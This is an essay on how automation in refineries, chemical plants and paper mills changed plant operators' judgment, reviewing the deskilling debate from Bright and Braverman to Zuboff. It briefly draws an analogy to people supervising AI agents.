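# Operator judgment in automated factories, and its lessons for overseeing AI agents

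## How plant operators became supervisors of automation

Operators in the process industries are responsible for keeping a process running within its limits. These industries include oil refining, chemicals, pulp and paper, food and power generation. At the start of the twentieth century, operators stood at the equipment and did most of the controlling by hand. By the 1990s, operators in many large plants sat in a control room and watched screens while computers moved the valves. Researchers studying the same machinery and jobs disagree about how this change affected operators' judgment.

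### A continuous process and its control loops

In a continuous process, material flows through the plant day and night. Wood chips move through a paper mill's digester, a tall vessel in which heat and chemicals free the fibres. Crude oil passes through a refinery's distillation column, which separates it by boiling point. A chemical plant's reactor converts raw materials into other substances. Kluge (2014) points out in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, a book on operator training, that such a process changes even when nobody intervenes. Crude from different fields contains different amounts of sulphur, summer heat warms the equipment, and a disturbance in one vessel spreads to the next. The process also responds slowly. An operator may wait minutes to see the effect of an adjustment, and some plants take days to start up.

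Plants hold each temperature, pressure, flow and level steady with a control loop. For example, a reactor whose reaction gives off heat may be cooled by water running through a jacket around the vessel. If the target temperature, or setpoint, is 80 °C and a sensor measures 83 °C, a controller calculates the three-degree error and opens the cooling-water valve further. When the sensor registers that the temperature is falling, the controller begins to close the valve again. This cycle repeats for as long as the plant runs.

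The standard industrial controller calculates its output from three terms:

valve opening = k₁·e + k₂·∫e dt + k₃·de/dt

Here *e* is the error, and engineers choose the three constants to suit the process. The first term responds to the current error. The second adds up past error, so a small but persistent deviation keeps moving the valve. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which lets the controller act before the deviation grows large.

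Inventors arrived at these rules partly by watching people. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) describes how Morris Leeds, Elmer Sperry and others saw that a good operator anticipates an error as it builds and compensates for one that persists. *Process Control*, a set of lecture slides by Åström, quotes I. M. Stein of the instrument maker Leeds & Northrup, who credited operators with observing even how fast a rate of change was changing. But the inventors copied only the skill of holding a known quantity at a known target. The formula doesn't test whether 80 °C is the right target or whether the sensor works. If the sensor drifts and reads three degrees low, the controller will hold the reactor at 83 °C while the panel shows 80 °C.

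### One task at four stages of automation

Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control*, a history written for chemical engineers, describes a photograph from about 1887 of an operator controlling a reactor's temperature by hand. He sits beside a vessel that makes nitroglycerine at Nobel's explosives factory in Ardeer, Scotland, watching its thermometer and adjusting the cooling water. His stool has one leg, so that if he dozes off the fall will wake him. The thermometer measures the temperature, and he performs every other step in the control loop, deciding how far to turn the valve and when to turn it back, and turning it himself. He can also hear, smell and feel the vessel next to him.

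*The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* (Nimmo, 2008), a practitioner's account in the trade press, describes a time when every operator worked outside. The job included taking and testing samples, greasing machines and draining lines. Newcomers ran errands and took samples while they watched the others and learned each job in turn.

Instrument panels came next. Bennett estimates that American industry bought more than 75,000 automatic controllers between 1925 and 1935, most of them simple on-off devices. With one of the better models on the reactor, compressed air moved the cooling valve and a pen drew the temperature on a paper chart. The operator now read the chart, often in a brick shelter close to the equipment, and could see the last several hours as well as the current temperature. If he judged that the pen had strayed too far from the desired line, he reset the target or adjusted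 the controller's knobs, largely by trial and error. He still had outside duties. Many manufacturers also advised customers to send part of the steam or water through a second valve, which the operator set by hand when the load changed a lot, leaving the smaller corrections to the controller.

Plants soon came to depend on the controllers. Pitt writes that in 1951 an Asian government asked the American designers of a new refinery to remove most of its automatic controls, so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and working valves. The officials were willing to accept poorer quality, but the designers studied the idea and replied that the refinery could not run that way.

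In the third stage, air lines and later electric wires carried the readings to a central control room, where recorders, switches and alarm lights covered a long wall. One person could now follow a whole section of the plant. The operator saw the reactor's temperature chart next to the charts for feed and pressure, and could judge whether a drift had started upstream. From the panel, he could change the target or operate the valve himself, but he could no longer put a hand near the vessel. Nimmo describes operators at these walls as very good at spotting patterns across many trends. In a serious upset, colleagues would join the operator and divide the panel according to who knew which part.

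The first plant computers left this arrangement in place. The computer that went into service at Texaco's Port Arthur refinery in 1959 adjusted the targets of ordinary controllers. Pitt notes in the second part of *Taking a Look Back at Control* that a plant with this setup kept working when its computer was off. The Port Arthur computer raised the conversion of propylene to gasoline from 80% to 91% and paid for itself in under three years.

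The fourth stage began in 1975, when Yokogawa, Honeywell and Bristol each introduced a distributed control system, a network of computers that runs a plant's control loops and shows them on screens. To check the reactor, the operator opens a page with a diagram of the vessel and some numbers on it, decides whether the numbers make sense together, which may mean opening other pages, and then enters a new target with a keyboard or mouse. Harrold (2008), in *Fitting the Workplace to the Worker*, recalls that fifteen-inch monitors replaced the long panels, and that designers tried to make up for the lost overview by adding more monitors and alarms. A plant could go from 150 alarm lights to over 2,000 alarms. Operators often spoke to the people outside by radio instead of face to face. Nimmo calls the result a keyhole view, and adds that the early systems' trend displays were so bad that operators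 mostly stopped using them.

Nimmo and Harrold agree closely, but they are not independent sources, because Harrold's article relies on Nimmo as its main expert. Nimmo runs a consultancy that advises on control rooms. Neither says how many plants made the change. Nimmo also reports that the change has benefits in an emergency, when operators in a control room far from the process can concentrate on shutting the unit down, out of reach of a fire or toxic release.

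Not every plant went through all four stages, and some went through them later than others. Some still use pneumatic controllers. Kluge found steel plants where operators can see the casting line through a control room window, while operators in a nuclear plant learn almost everything about the process from instruments.

### Board operators, field operators and alarms

Central control rooms split the operator's job between board operators, who work at the control-room screens, and field operators, who work out in the plant. Kluge, drawing on earlier research in refineries and petrochemical plants, describes a typical shift as having a leader, one board operator and two to five field operators. The board operator has the overall view and coordinates everyone else. Field operators take samples, warm up equipment, prepare machines for repair and look for leaks or worn parts. They also act as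 what Kluge calls a "human sensor", checking whether the plant's own sensors are correct. When something goes wrong, they get there first and can confirm or refute what the screens show.

Alarms are supposed to direct the board operator's attention. An engineer sets a limit, say 90 °C for the reactor, and the system lights a signal and sounds a buzzer when the reading crosses it. A single alarm often means little by itself. Because the parts of a plant affect one another, one failure can push many readings past their limits within seconds. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could change the state of 500 alarm indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two. Operators therefore tend to face an alarm flood, more alarms in a short time than they can read and act on, just when they most need to know what happened first.

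An automatic shutdown system backs up the alarms. If the reactor passes a higher limit, say 110 °C, the system cuts the feed and brings the unit to a safe state without waiting for anyone. Operators are still needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) states that in nuclear plants, automatic safeguards respond to extreme conditions, but people must carry out the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely themselves. Some chemical plants go further and count a person's response to an alarm as one of their protections against a major accident. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets out the standard the agency expects of such arrangements and notes that these alarms need more administration and documentation than ordinary ones.

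Shutting down early is the cautious choice, but the plant loses production, and restarting is slow and expensive. So an operator who sees the temperature climbing has to weigh safety against output while still unsure of the cause.

### Supervisory control and operator judgment

In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment controlling while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Sheridan and Hennessy, who edited the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, divide the person's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments from moment to moment, intervenes less often, and may not use what they learn to change the plan until much later. In *Automation*, a separate short statement, Sheridan lists diagnosing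 problems as its own function, between monitoring and intervening.

Operator judgment is the ability to tell what state the process is in, why, and what to do, including when instruments or instructions are wrong. Its four parts are noticing, diagnosing, acting and doubting the instruments.

Suppose scale slowly builds up in the reactor's cooling jacket. The controller compensates by opening the valve further, so the temperature stays at 80 °C and no alarm sounds. An operator will notice the problem only by looking at the valve, which has gradually gone from 40% open to 75%. The operator then has to diagnose the cause, because warmer cooling water or a more reactive feed would look the same on the screen. The next decision is whether to cut the feed, arrange a cleaning or stop the unit, each of which has different drawbacks. The valve reading may also be wrong, so a careful operator will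 ask someone in the field to check the valve.

Regulators care about much the same abilities. HSE (2001) sets out a method for checking whether a chemical plant has enough operators, based on how reliably and quickly the staff can detect an incident, diagnose it and recover to a safe state. Doubting the instruments matters at all three stages, because a false reading can mislead an operator at any of them. But Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators who distrust a sound system waste time checking its details. They also cite a study of the opposite mistake, in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer although they had evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

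How much judgment operators need depends on the situation. Kluge separates routine running from rare but familiar work, such as a start-up, and from abnormal situations. Written procedures cover routine running and start-ups, though operators who have not done a start-up for a year may be slow or clumsy at it. In an abnormal situation, either no procedure fits or nobody can tell which one does, so operators have to reason from what they know about the plant.

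### What fieldwork can and cannot establish

Much of what researchers know about operator judgment comes from workplace ethnography, in which an observer spends long periods at a site, watching people work and asking them about it. The method is good at finding out what people do and know, including things that appear in no manual. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes a field study at two Canadian nuclear plants, one with an older control room and one with somewhat more computer technology. Roth and her colleagues found that operators in quiet periods were doing something closer to problem solving than to staying alert and waiting for a signal, as was commonly assumed. Operators in both plants had devised ways to suppress meaningless changes on their displays, to make important readings stand out, and to get information from the equipment that its designers had not meant it to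 give. A questionnaire written in advance would probably have missed these tricks. Interviews alone might have missed some of them too, and Sheridan urges researchers to monitor what people do, as opposed to what they say they do.

One weakness of the method is its small samples. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a follow-up study in a more automated nuclear plant, draws on eleven operators and about 88 hours of observation. That is enough to see how people watch a plant that is running well, but too little to expect to observe an emergency or to estimate how common a habit is across an industry. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, an article from the same line of research, treats generalizing from one work setting as a fundamental challenge. To address this, it compared plants with different control rooms and found strong similarities in what made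 monitoring hard and how operators coped.

Causes are even harder to establish, because companies that replaced panels with screens often also merged control rooms, moved them away from the process and changed who rotated through which job, all within a few years. An observer who later finds that operators understand the process poorly cannot tell which change was responsible, or whether the previous generation understood it any better. Simulators and laboratory experiments can isolate one change at a time, but Sheridan and Hennessy warn that a simplified task may leave out the conditions that matter in a working plant.

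An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal, makes its own plan and carries it out with software tools. A person who supervises one is in a similar position to a plant operator. The supervisor sets the goal, follows the work through logs and summaries that the agent itself largely produces, and has to step in when something goes wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that the term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with a manager who gives general directives to human staff and gets summaries back.

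## The view that automation took judgment away from operators

Many sociologists who studied automated factories concluded that operators exercised less judgment as machines took over control. They argued that engineers make most of the decisions in advance, when designing the control system, and that operators need less knowledge than before, learn the job faster and have less say in how the plant runs. The case rests on a business-school study from the 1950s, a Marxist book from the 1970s, and fieldwork in a chemical works and several paper mills.

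### Bright's curve

James Bright began studying automated factories at Harvard Business School in 1954 and published *Automation and Management* in 1958. He analysed thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the time, including a Ford engine plant, a bakery, a small oil refinery and a fertilizer plant. Bright wrote for managers, and he worried that companies would demand more education than automated jobs needed. Braverman relied heavily on this study in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), partly because few others had looked closely at what automated jobs involved. Most writers on the subject worked from general impressions or conversations with a few industrialists.

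Bright ranked machinery on a scale of seventeen levels, running from work with bare hands to machines that correct their own action. He placed every operation in each factory on the scale and asked what it demanded of the worker in knowledge, experience, decision-making and so on. Braverman summarizes the results in four bands:

| Levels | Who or what controls the work | Skill the operator needs |
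|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker | Rises |
| 5–8 | The machine, though it still depends on the worker | Some skills rise, but the total falls |
| 9–11 | The machine, which also signals its own needs | Most skills fall |
| 12–17 | The machine, which adjusts its own action | Falls steeply, in places to nil |

Bright drew this as a curve and called it the "hump in skill requirements". In his example, a metalworker who shapes metal with a file needs dexterity. If he guides a powered tool instead, he becomes a machinist and must also know how to adjust and direct a more complex machine. Once the machine guides its own tool, a less skilled "machine operator" can usually run it. At the top of the scale, instruments inspect the product and feed corrections back to the machine. The worker patrols, a job Bright compared to a watchman's.

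Control loops in a process plant belong near the top of this scale, because they measure and correct continuously. The curve therefore implies that operators in an automated refinery need much less skill than those who worked the valves by hand. Bright said he was "startled" by how little upgrading of skills he found. He presented his conclusions to several hundred industrialists and in talks to perhaps 3,000 people, and met little disagreement except about maintenance work.

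The curve is less reliable than it looks. Bright described it as a "suggested average experience", and *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work* (Adler and Borys, 1994) points out that researchers like Bright split jobs into separate skills but had no method for weighting them. A job that loses dexterity and gains responsibility could score higher or lower overall, depending on the weights.

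A more serious problem is that Bright defined a truly automatic machine as one that needs no human help for its *normal* functioning, but operators need judgment most when the process is not functioning normally. Their contribution to routine production could fall to nothing even though a single wrong diagnosis might still wreck the reactor.

### Braverman's argument applied to process plants

Braverman used Bright's evidence and tried to explain its cause. Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, had wanted managers to study craft work, find the best method and give it back to workers as detailed instructions. Braverman argued that automation let managers finish what Taylor had started by moving planning to engineers and offices and leaving workers only to carry out the plans.

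Braverman's clearest case was the numerically controlled machine tool. A traditional machinist reads a drawing and decides how to cut the part. With numerical control, a planner makes those decisions, a clerk punches them into a paper tape, and a cheaper operator runs the machine. In one survey of companies, training a conventional operator cost about twelve times as much as training an operator for the new machines. Braverman calculated from this that four years of training could shrink to four months. He blamed the owners rather than the machinery, because he thought people could use the same machines in many ways and owners chose this one for cheap labour and control.

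Chemical operators were a difficult case for Braverman because other sociologists presented them as the exception. Robert Blauner, in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), had argued that industrial work became more alienating up to the assembly line and then less so in continuous-process plants. Braverman replied that even Blauner admitted chemical operators didn't need to know any chemistry. He cited US government figures from June 1971 showing that the top grade of chemical operator earned less on average than the lowest grade of maintenance mechanic. He also quoted a report from a coal-tar distillery in Lyons in 1949, where continuous distillation and better instruments had cut the time needed to train a good distiller from six months to three weeks. Few people, he wrote, had stopped to ask "whether it is harder to learn to read a dial than to tell time".

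The Lyons figure is the best of this evidence because it compares the same job before and after a change. But three weeks may be long enough to learn to run a still that is working properly, and much too short to learn to recognize its faults.

Pay is a weaker guide to operators' skill. Joan Woodward, a British researcher on industrial organization, argued that operators had real perceptual and conceptual skills, but that nobody outside their own firm recognized them. Firms therefore hired operators as semi-skilled workers and struggled to keep good ones. Braverman found this convoluted and asked why employers, who usually reward intellectual skills more than manual ones, did not do so here. One possible answer is that much of what an operator learns concerns a particular plant, so a rival employer has little reason to pay for it.

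The remark about telling the time leaves out what operators do with a reading. Anyone can see that a valve is 75% open, but it takes familiarity with the plant to suspect scale in the cooling jacket. Braverman himself quotes a chemical operator who insisted that the job took skill and complained that his supervisor thought chimps could do it. Braverman uses the quote to show management's low opinion of the job, but it also shows that at least one operator disagreed.

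### Three meanings of deskilling

Braverman's book inspired fifty years of research and debate, according to Anderson, Ling and Brophy, in *Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital Fifty Years On*. Much of the debate has been about deskilling, a word that people use for three different claims:

- **The job needs less skill.** Someone can now run the process adequately with less knowledge than before. Bright's curve and the Lyons training times are evidence about this.
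- **Workers have less skill.** The operators now in the plant know less than their predecessors did. To test this, a researcher would have to find out what operators know, perhaps by giving two generations the same fault to diagnose.
- **Workers may use less of their skill.** Operators know what to do, but rules, locked settings or supervisors prevent them from doing it. This is a loss of discretion.

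The skill a job requires, the operator's discretion and the operator's knowledge can each decline without the others. Suppose a plant automates the panel of an operator with thirty years' experience. The job immediately requires less skill, but the operator knows as much as before. If the company also locks the controller settings so that only engineers can change them, the operator loses discretion but still no knowledge. Knowledge may be lost later, either because unused skill decays, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned, or because a successor never has the chance to acquire it.

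Braverman expected skill and discretion to decline together. Adler and Borys object that he asserted this link without testing it. Lost skill and lost discretion also need different remedies. A company can restore discretion by changing a rule, but doing so could be dangerous if its operators no longer understand the process.

### The chemical works at Riverside

In *Living with Capitalism* (1977), Theo Nichols and Huw Beynon examined whether work in a modern chemical plant was as liberating as Blauner had suggested. Beynon recalls in *After the Long Boom* (2019) that petrochemicals then counted as the most advanced form of manufacturing in Britain. The industry had £400,000 of capital for each operative, compared with £3,000 in the motor industry. Nichols and Beynon studied a new site on the Severn estuary where a large international company made fertilizer and other products. They called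 the company ChemCo and the site Riverside. Over several years they visited the plants and interviewed workers, foremen and managers.

The plant's complexity impressed the researchers, but the amount of heavy labour struck them more. Men spent their days and nights lifting sacks of fertilizer that weighed about 50 kilograms each. *In the Company Union*, Rossiter's (1977) review of the book, notes that half the workforce did strenuous physical work of this sort, while control-room workers faced loneliness, isolation and continual stress. Managers told the researchers that two kinds of work were emerging, "scientific work" and "donkey work". The company had introduced job rotation and "job enrichment", but one man said that this meant moving from one boring, dirty job to another and left him "knackered" instead of enriched.

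Beynon considers all this closer to Marx and Braverman than to any story of technology freeing workers. That seems right for the workforce as a whole, since huge investment in automation had left many men with jobs that needed almost no knowledge of the process. But those jobs are much weaker evidence about operator judgment. Somebody who loads sacks makes no control decisions that a machine could take over, so automation cannot have taken that kind of judgment from him. The continual stress in the control room also doesn't fit well with Bright's watchman, who contributes little mental effort. Monotony can be stressful, but these operators may also have been making decisions that mattered.

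What managers wanted was clearer. About twenty years later, after the industry had gone through years of restructuring, Beynon visited one of its plants, which made and packed tablets. The manager told him that he wanted workers "as near as possible to robots while remaining human beings".

### How discretion moved to engineers in the paper mills

Paper mills are a better place to look for lost judgment, because their operators had craft knowledge to lose. *The Transformation of Work Revisited* (Vallas and Beck, 1996) used case studies of pulp and paper mills to examine how new technology and new management methods affected shop-floor workers. It found that work became more standardized and that discretion moved from people with craft knowledge to people with engineering knowledge. Many scholars at the time had expected computers and flatter hierarchies to make factories more flexible and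 give workers a larger part in running them.

Under craft control, for example, an operator at a mill's digester who thought a load of wet chips was cooking badly would raise the temperature on their own authority, perhaps because of how earlier wet loads had behaved in that vessel. Under engineering control, a process engineer would calculate a target and a permitted range from plant data, and the operator would keep the reading within that range. To go outside it, the operator would need permission and would have to support the request with measurements, because their memory of how the digester had behaved before would carry little weight.

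Vallas (2000), in *Manufacturing Knowledge*, draws on fieldwork in three pulp and paper mills to describe how engineers won this position. As the new systems came in, process engineers derided manual workers' knowledge, often subtly. This influenced managers, who began to demand formal credentials, which limited the jobs manual workers could move into. Engineers eventually gained exclusive control of the analytic work and came to treat it as naturally theirs.

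This is the most convincing evidence for the view that operators lost judgment, and it shows that they lost discretion. Nobody in this account shows that operators were incapable of analysis. Managers screened them by credentials, and Vallas argues that the new technology had made the old inequalities unnecessary. Workers' knowledge could have survived the change, at least for a time. But operators who never get to analyse the process have little chance to become good at it, so a rule about who may do the analysis could eventually produce the ignorance that the engineers alleged.

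Vallas also explains the loss differently from Braverman, who traced it to owners who wanted cheap labour and control. In the mills Vallas studied, much of the pressure came from one occupation defending its status against another, which could happen under any owner. Neither account settles whether the mills made worse decisions afterwards. Engineers with good data will sometimes be right where craft tradition is wrong, but the loss is serious if operators noticed things that the engineers' measurements missed.

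The effects on operators also varied between mills. *New Technologies and Work Organization* (Dougherty, 1998), an overview of this research, contrasts Vallas and Beck's findings with those of Shoshana Zuboff, who saw some operators gain a new mastery of the process.

### Evidence that skills survived or grew

In *Deskilling or enskilling?*, Penn and Scattergood (1985) challenged Braverman with evidence collected from three British paper mills in the spring and summer of 1984. They examined how technological change since 1970 had affected the division of labour. They proposed a "compensatory theory of skill", in which new technology reduces some skills and increases others, and accepted a modified version of it based on the evidence. Their most important finding was a rapid increase in maintenance skills.

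Bright, by contrast, had reported that the engineer at one plant with a maintenance crew of 700 needed only three or four competent electronic repairmen per shift, and had estimated that about 1% of the crew needed specialized skill. The two findings need not conflict, because almost thirty years of development in electronics separate them, and Penn and Scattergood's mills had computer controls.

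Operators gain little, though, from a rise in maintenance skill. If technicians understand the mill better and board operators understand it worse, the average may stay the same while the person who has to respond to an upset at night knows less. A later study, *Continuities and change in skilled work* (1988), covered five paper plants in Britain, Australia and the United States and found a basic division between skilled and nonskilled work in all of them. Where work is divided this way, skills gained by one group do not automatically spread to the other.

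Penn and Scattergood found that production workers used their traditional, detailed understanding of how paper is made to interpret computer-controlled dials and meters and respond to them. This is a good answer to Braverman's comparison with telling the time, because the dials were useful only to someone who knew papermaking. But it may not hold for workers hired later. The study covered changes that began in 1970, so many of the operators interviewed in 1984 could have learned papermaking before the computers arrived. Evidence from one summer cannot show whether their successors would come to understand it as well as they did.

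Adler and Borys used the 1980 US census to compare manufacturing industries with 20.3 million employees in total, measuring mechanization mainly by the value of equipment per worker. Jobs in more mechanized industries scored higher on some kinds of skill and lower on others. When they weighted each kind by its effect on wages, skill was slightly higher overall in the more mechanized industries, which counts against a general law of deskilling. But they compared industries at one date and did not follow any job through automation, so their results cannot show what happened to refinery or paper-mill operators in particular. Adler's reading of Marx in *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (1990) treats deskilling as real but local and short-term, within a long rise in skill.

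David Halle found that workers at an automated chemical plant in New Jersey knew things about the plant that management did not, which is evidence against the idea that workers' knowledge simply passes to management. For *America's Working Man* (1984), he spent six years talking and listening to them at the factory, in the tavern across the road, in their homes, at union meetings and on fishing trips. A shorter study might have missed this knowledge, because workers may have good reasons to keep a shortcut or an undocumented fix from a manager, or from a researcher who visits for a week. Halle studied only one plant, and workers at others may have had less to hide. But where operators do hold such knowledge, a manager who judges the job by its official description will underestimate what it requires, and may not learn what the plant depended on until the people who knew have retired.

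## The view that judgment became more abstract, and that managers decided whether it grew

Blauner, whose account of chemical work Braverman attacked, argued in *Alienation and Freedom* that operators had exchanged manual skill for responsibility. He compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical workers, using a national survey from 1947 and interviews at a chemical plant. The chemical operators made little by hand. They looked after expensive equipment, moved around freely, set their own pace in quiet hours and answered for mistakes that could cost the company a great deal. Blauner thought this gave them more control over their work, and a better sense of its purpose, than assembly-line workers had.

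But responsibility is different from judgment, because a company can make someone responsible for a reactor years before they have learned how it behaves. Blauner's account therefore leaves open what operators need to know once the manual skill has gone. Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard Business School, gave the fullest answer in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Zuboff argued that computers made operators' judgment depend less on their senses and more on reasoning about data. This new kind of judgment could go deeper than the old, but managers largely decided whether operators had the chance to develop it.

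### Three pulp mills

Zuboff studied eight American-run workplaces over about five years. Three were pulp mills. *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), a critical review in Management Today, lists the others as a telephone company, two large clerical offices, the Brazilian branch of an international bank and a drug company. Much of the book is therefore about office work, and its general claims rest on office workers as well as process operators.

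The book calls the mills Piney Wood, Tiger Creek and Cedar Bluff. Piney Wood was a large mill whose owners were putting the whole process under computer control, with operators working at screens in a new control room. Cedar Bluff was a newer plant that had relied on computers from the start and organized its workers in teams. Tiger Creek supplied the book's main example of operators working with cost data. Because the mills differed in age, equipment and organization, comparing any two of them cannot show which difference mattered.

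Zuboff watched people at work, interviewed them and built her concepts from what they said, felt and did. According to her website, every workplace in the research had recently moved from traditional to computer-mediated work. She wanted to study people at that moment because, she argues, they stop noticing whatever they are used to and can describe it only when something disrupts it. She compares this to early photography, when people argued keenly about how the camera's view differed from the eye's until they learned to think photographically and stopped talking about distortion. Operators who have just lost contact with the pulp can explain why that contact mattered, but may no longer be able to after ten years of computer-mediated work.

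### From touching pulp to reasoning about it

Before the conversion, operators judged pulp partly by how it felt and smelled. Zuboff called this action-centered skill, know-how that people use through the body, learn by watching, imitating and doing, and seldom put into words. An older example in her book is James Davis, later US Secretary of Labor, who learned to puddle iron at a furnace as his father's helper and never studied the chemistry. Mill managers meant this kind of skill when they talked about the "art" of running a plant. Zuboff believed such work involved thought, but that an operator could respond to a physical cue without first reasoning out what it meant, as long as the equipment was there to provide the cue.

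Computer control separated workers from the equipment. Workers repeatedly told Zuboff that they felt vulnerable, frustrated and no longer in control. Many distrusted the data outright, unsure both what the numbers meant and what their own actions had done. An operator who turns a valve by hand can feel it move and hear the flow change, but one who types a new target sees only another number. According to Management Today, operators made do with closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk, and with mental images. An engineer told Zuboff that a dash on the screen had to call to mind a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

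Office workers had similar trouble. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981), an earlier paper based on fieldwork in several large organizations, describes a bank's data analyst who redid the computer's calculations by hand, although her reports then took almost twice as long. Staff at a bank branch entered transactions directly into a terminal but kept writing paper tickets too, because they wanted something they could put their hands on. The similar reactions of people in such different jobs support Zuboff's claim that the trouble came from losing contact with the thing they worked on. But some of the distrust was justified, since the analyst's data did sometimes arrive corrupted or disappear.

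To work well from a screen, operators needed what Zuboff called intellective skill, the ability to reason about a process from data. It combines abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. Suppose the level reading for that room of pulp climbs from 60% to 70% in half an hour.

Abstraction is the ability to work with the number while knowing what it stands for, in this case pulp that has risen by more than two feet. Explicit inference means reasoning from several readings to a cause. If the flow into the tank is steady, either less pulp is leaving or the level sensor is wrong. A drop in the current drawn by the outlet pump would suggest that the pump is moving less pulp. Procedural reasoning involves knowing how the computer system works and what it will do next. For example, an operator who knows that the controls will slow the feed at 80%, which will disturb the digester upstream,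 may decide to act before then.

Operators first had to learn to connect each reading to a piece of equipment, and many then moved on to trends, relationships and underlying causes. A screen can help with these because it puts readings from distant vessels side by side, which a walk through the mill cannot do. Zuboff expected the reasoning to become second nature again with enough practice, leaving attention free for improving the process. She called this stage intellective mastery and thought nobody could reach it without first working through the reasoning explicitly.

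### Automate and informate

The new skill depends on the data that computers produce about the work, which Zuboff thought older machinery did not provide. She coined the word "informate" for producing data that people can use to understand the work, as distinct from "automate", which means using a machine to do what a person did. A computerized control loop does both. It holds the digester at its target temperature and records every temperature, valve movement and change of target, so that someone can later compare the record with the quality of the pulp.

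The contrast with earlier machinery is less sharp than the pair of words suggests. Operators could already work out causes from the records on pen charts. Computers store far more and combine it with information no panel showed, such as the price of the chemicals going into the vessel. The change looks more like a large increase in what operators could find out than a wholly new ability.

Informating always follows from automating, but a company can ignore the data. Zuboff agreed with Braverman that industrial machinery had generally taken skill from workers. She also thought that if computers only removed action-centered skill, operators would probably not develop critical judgment at the screen. Braverman expected owners to use machinery to concentrate knowledge at the top, but Zuboff thought information technology gave them a reason to spread it, because the data is useless until someone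 interprets it. According to the summary in *The Limits of Hierarchy in an Informated Organization*, a chapter of Zuboff (1988), workers may gain responsibility and authority, but they may become more alienated than before if managers alone capture the information or nobody uses it.

### Three dilemmas as a causal chain

Zuboff organized the book around three dilemmas, of knowledge, authority and technique, but the links between them are scattered over more than 400 pages. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones set out to reconstruct those links. Two assistants trained in sociology and anthropology spent six months coding the text, and the team diagrammed the causes and effects, many of which form loops. Burton-Jones discussed a draft with Zuboff and found no reason to think the reading was wrong, though he does not suggest that she would have drawn the same diagram.

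The dilemma of knowledge begins when a computer turns the process into symbols. Operators lose the meaning they got from physical contact with the process and become apprehensive. Some concentrate harder on the data. They gain intellective skill, get more out of the system, and keep learning as they use it. Others disengage. At one site, workers who thought they deserved higher pay for the extra responsibility ignored some of the data, which Zuboff described as a more elegant protest than breaking machines.

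If operators do learn, they create the dilemma of authority, because managers' right to give orders had rested partly on the belief that they understood the plant better than the people they supervised. An operator who can see the same data may ask questions that a manager cannot answer. Managers who feel threatened by this can restrict who sees the data, keep analysis out of the operator's job, or buy systems that need less human involvement. Operators then have fewer chances to learn, and they withdraw because they have no discretion. This appears to confirm managers' belief that operators are not smart enough to be trusted with discretion and need close control.

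Managers cannot suppress the information completely, because the system keeps producing it. The dilemma of technique arises when they use it to watch people instead. One mill had a system that gave managers an overview of how operators were running the process, and operators worried that managers would second-guess their decisions minute by minute. Management Today notes that the record also prevented managers from punishing people arbitrarily. But workers under surveillance learned to protect themselves. At the telephone company, foremen manipulated the data because they did not trust their managers to interpret it correctly. In 1981, Zuboff had found bill collectors keying in work they had not done, so their managers saw high productivity figures that the month's revenue did not match.

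This last step also weakens the operators' own judgment, because intellective skill depends on reliable data. A pulp-mill operator can check a doubtful pump reading against other readings, but a shift log that colleagues have altered to avoid blame may mislead everyone who later tries to learn from it. Managers suffer too. One person Zuboff interviewed complained that the system could not give you "the heartbeat of the plant".

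Several links in the chain can lead to opposite outcomes. Apprehension may make a worker more or less attentive, and surveillance may produce obedience or resistance. Burton-Jones says that the theory cannot be used to predict the outcome in a given case. It helps identify what to look for after a plant converts, but it is hard to refute because attentive and indifferent operators both fit it. The link from opportunity to skill is more definite. If Zuboff is right, operators who are free to examine the data and act on it should come to understand the process better than similar operators who are not.

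### Cost data at Tiger Creek

Tiger Creek comes closest to showing that link in a plant. The mill's computerized Expense Tracking System (ETS) showed what the process was costing, and at first workers on the production line could see the same cost and price information as management. Before the system, operators had known the physical process but only guessed at its cost.

A simplified example shows why the data mattered. Imagine that an operator can bring pulp to the same brightness in two ways. One uses 20 kilograms of chemical A and 10 of chemical B for each tonne of pulp, and the other uses 17 of A and 15 of B. If A costs $1.00 a kilogram and B costs $0.40, then:

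cost per tonne = (price of A × amount of A) + (price of B × amount of B)

The first recipe costs $24 a tonne and the second $23, a difference of $800 a day at 800 tonnes a day. An operator without prices might see that both recipes work and prefer the more expensive one because it uses less material. With prices on the screen, the operator can try a change, check that the quality has held, and see by the end of the shift whether it saved money.

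Tiger Creek's operators used the system to replace their guesses with figures, and made very profitable changes to the process. But managers resisted letting operators take responsibility for the system, took over the operators' work on it, and cut off their access. Kirkus Reviews describes a wider pattern in the book, in which managers either stonewalled operators' initiatives or presented the ideas as their own.

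One operator said, "The managers have a bigger job security problem." The operators had a union and the managers did not, so the managers needed to prove their worth. Zuboff thought the motive was authority, since people would keep believing in the hierarchy only if managers kept reaffirming the difference between themselves and the operators. Either motive alone could explain what the managers did.

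Management Today found this account too subjective and objected, somewhat unfairly, that Zuboff never considers whether ordinary pressure for profit might explain the disappointments in the book. In passages that Burton-Jones quotes, Zuboff calls economic logic perhaps the most compelling reason that managers concentrate on automation, since a company can often justify new technology only by the labour it replaces. Profit also doesn't easily explain what happened at Tiger Creek, where managers shut down something that was making money.

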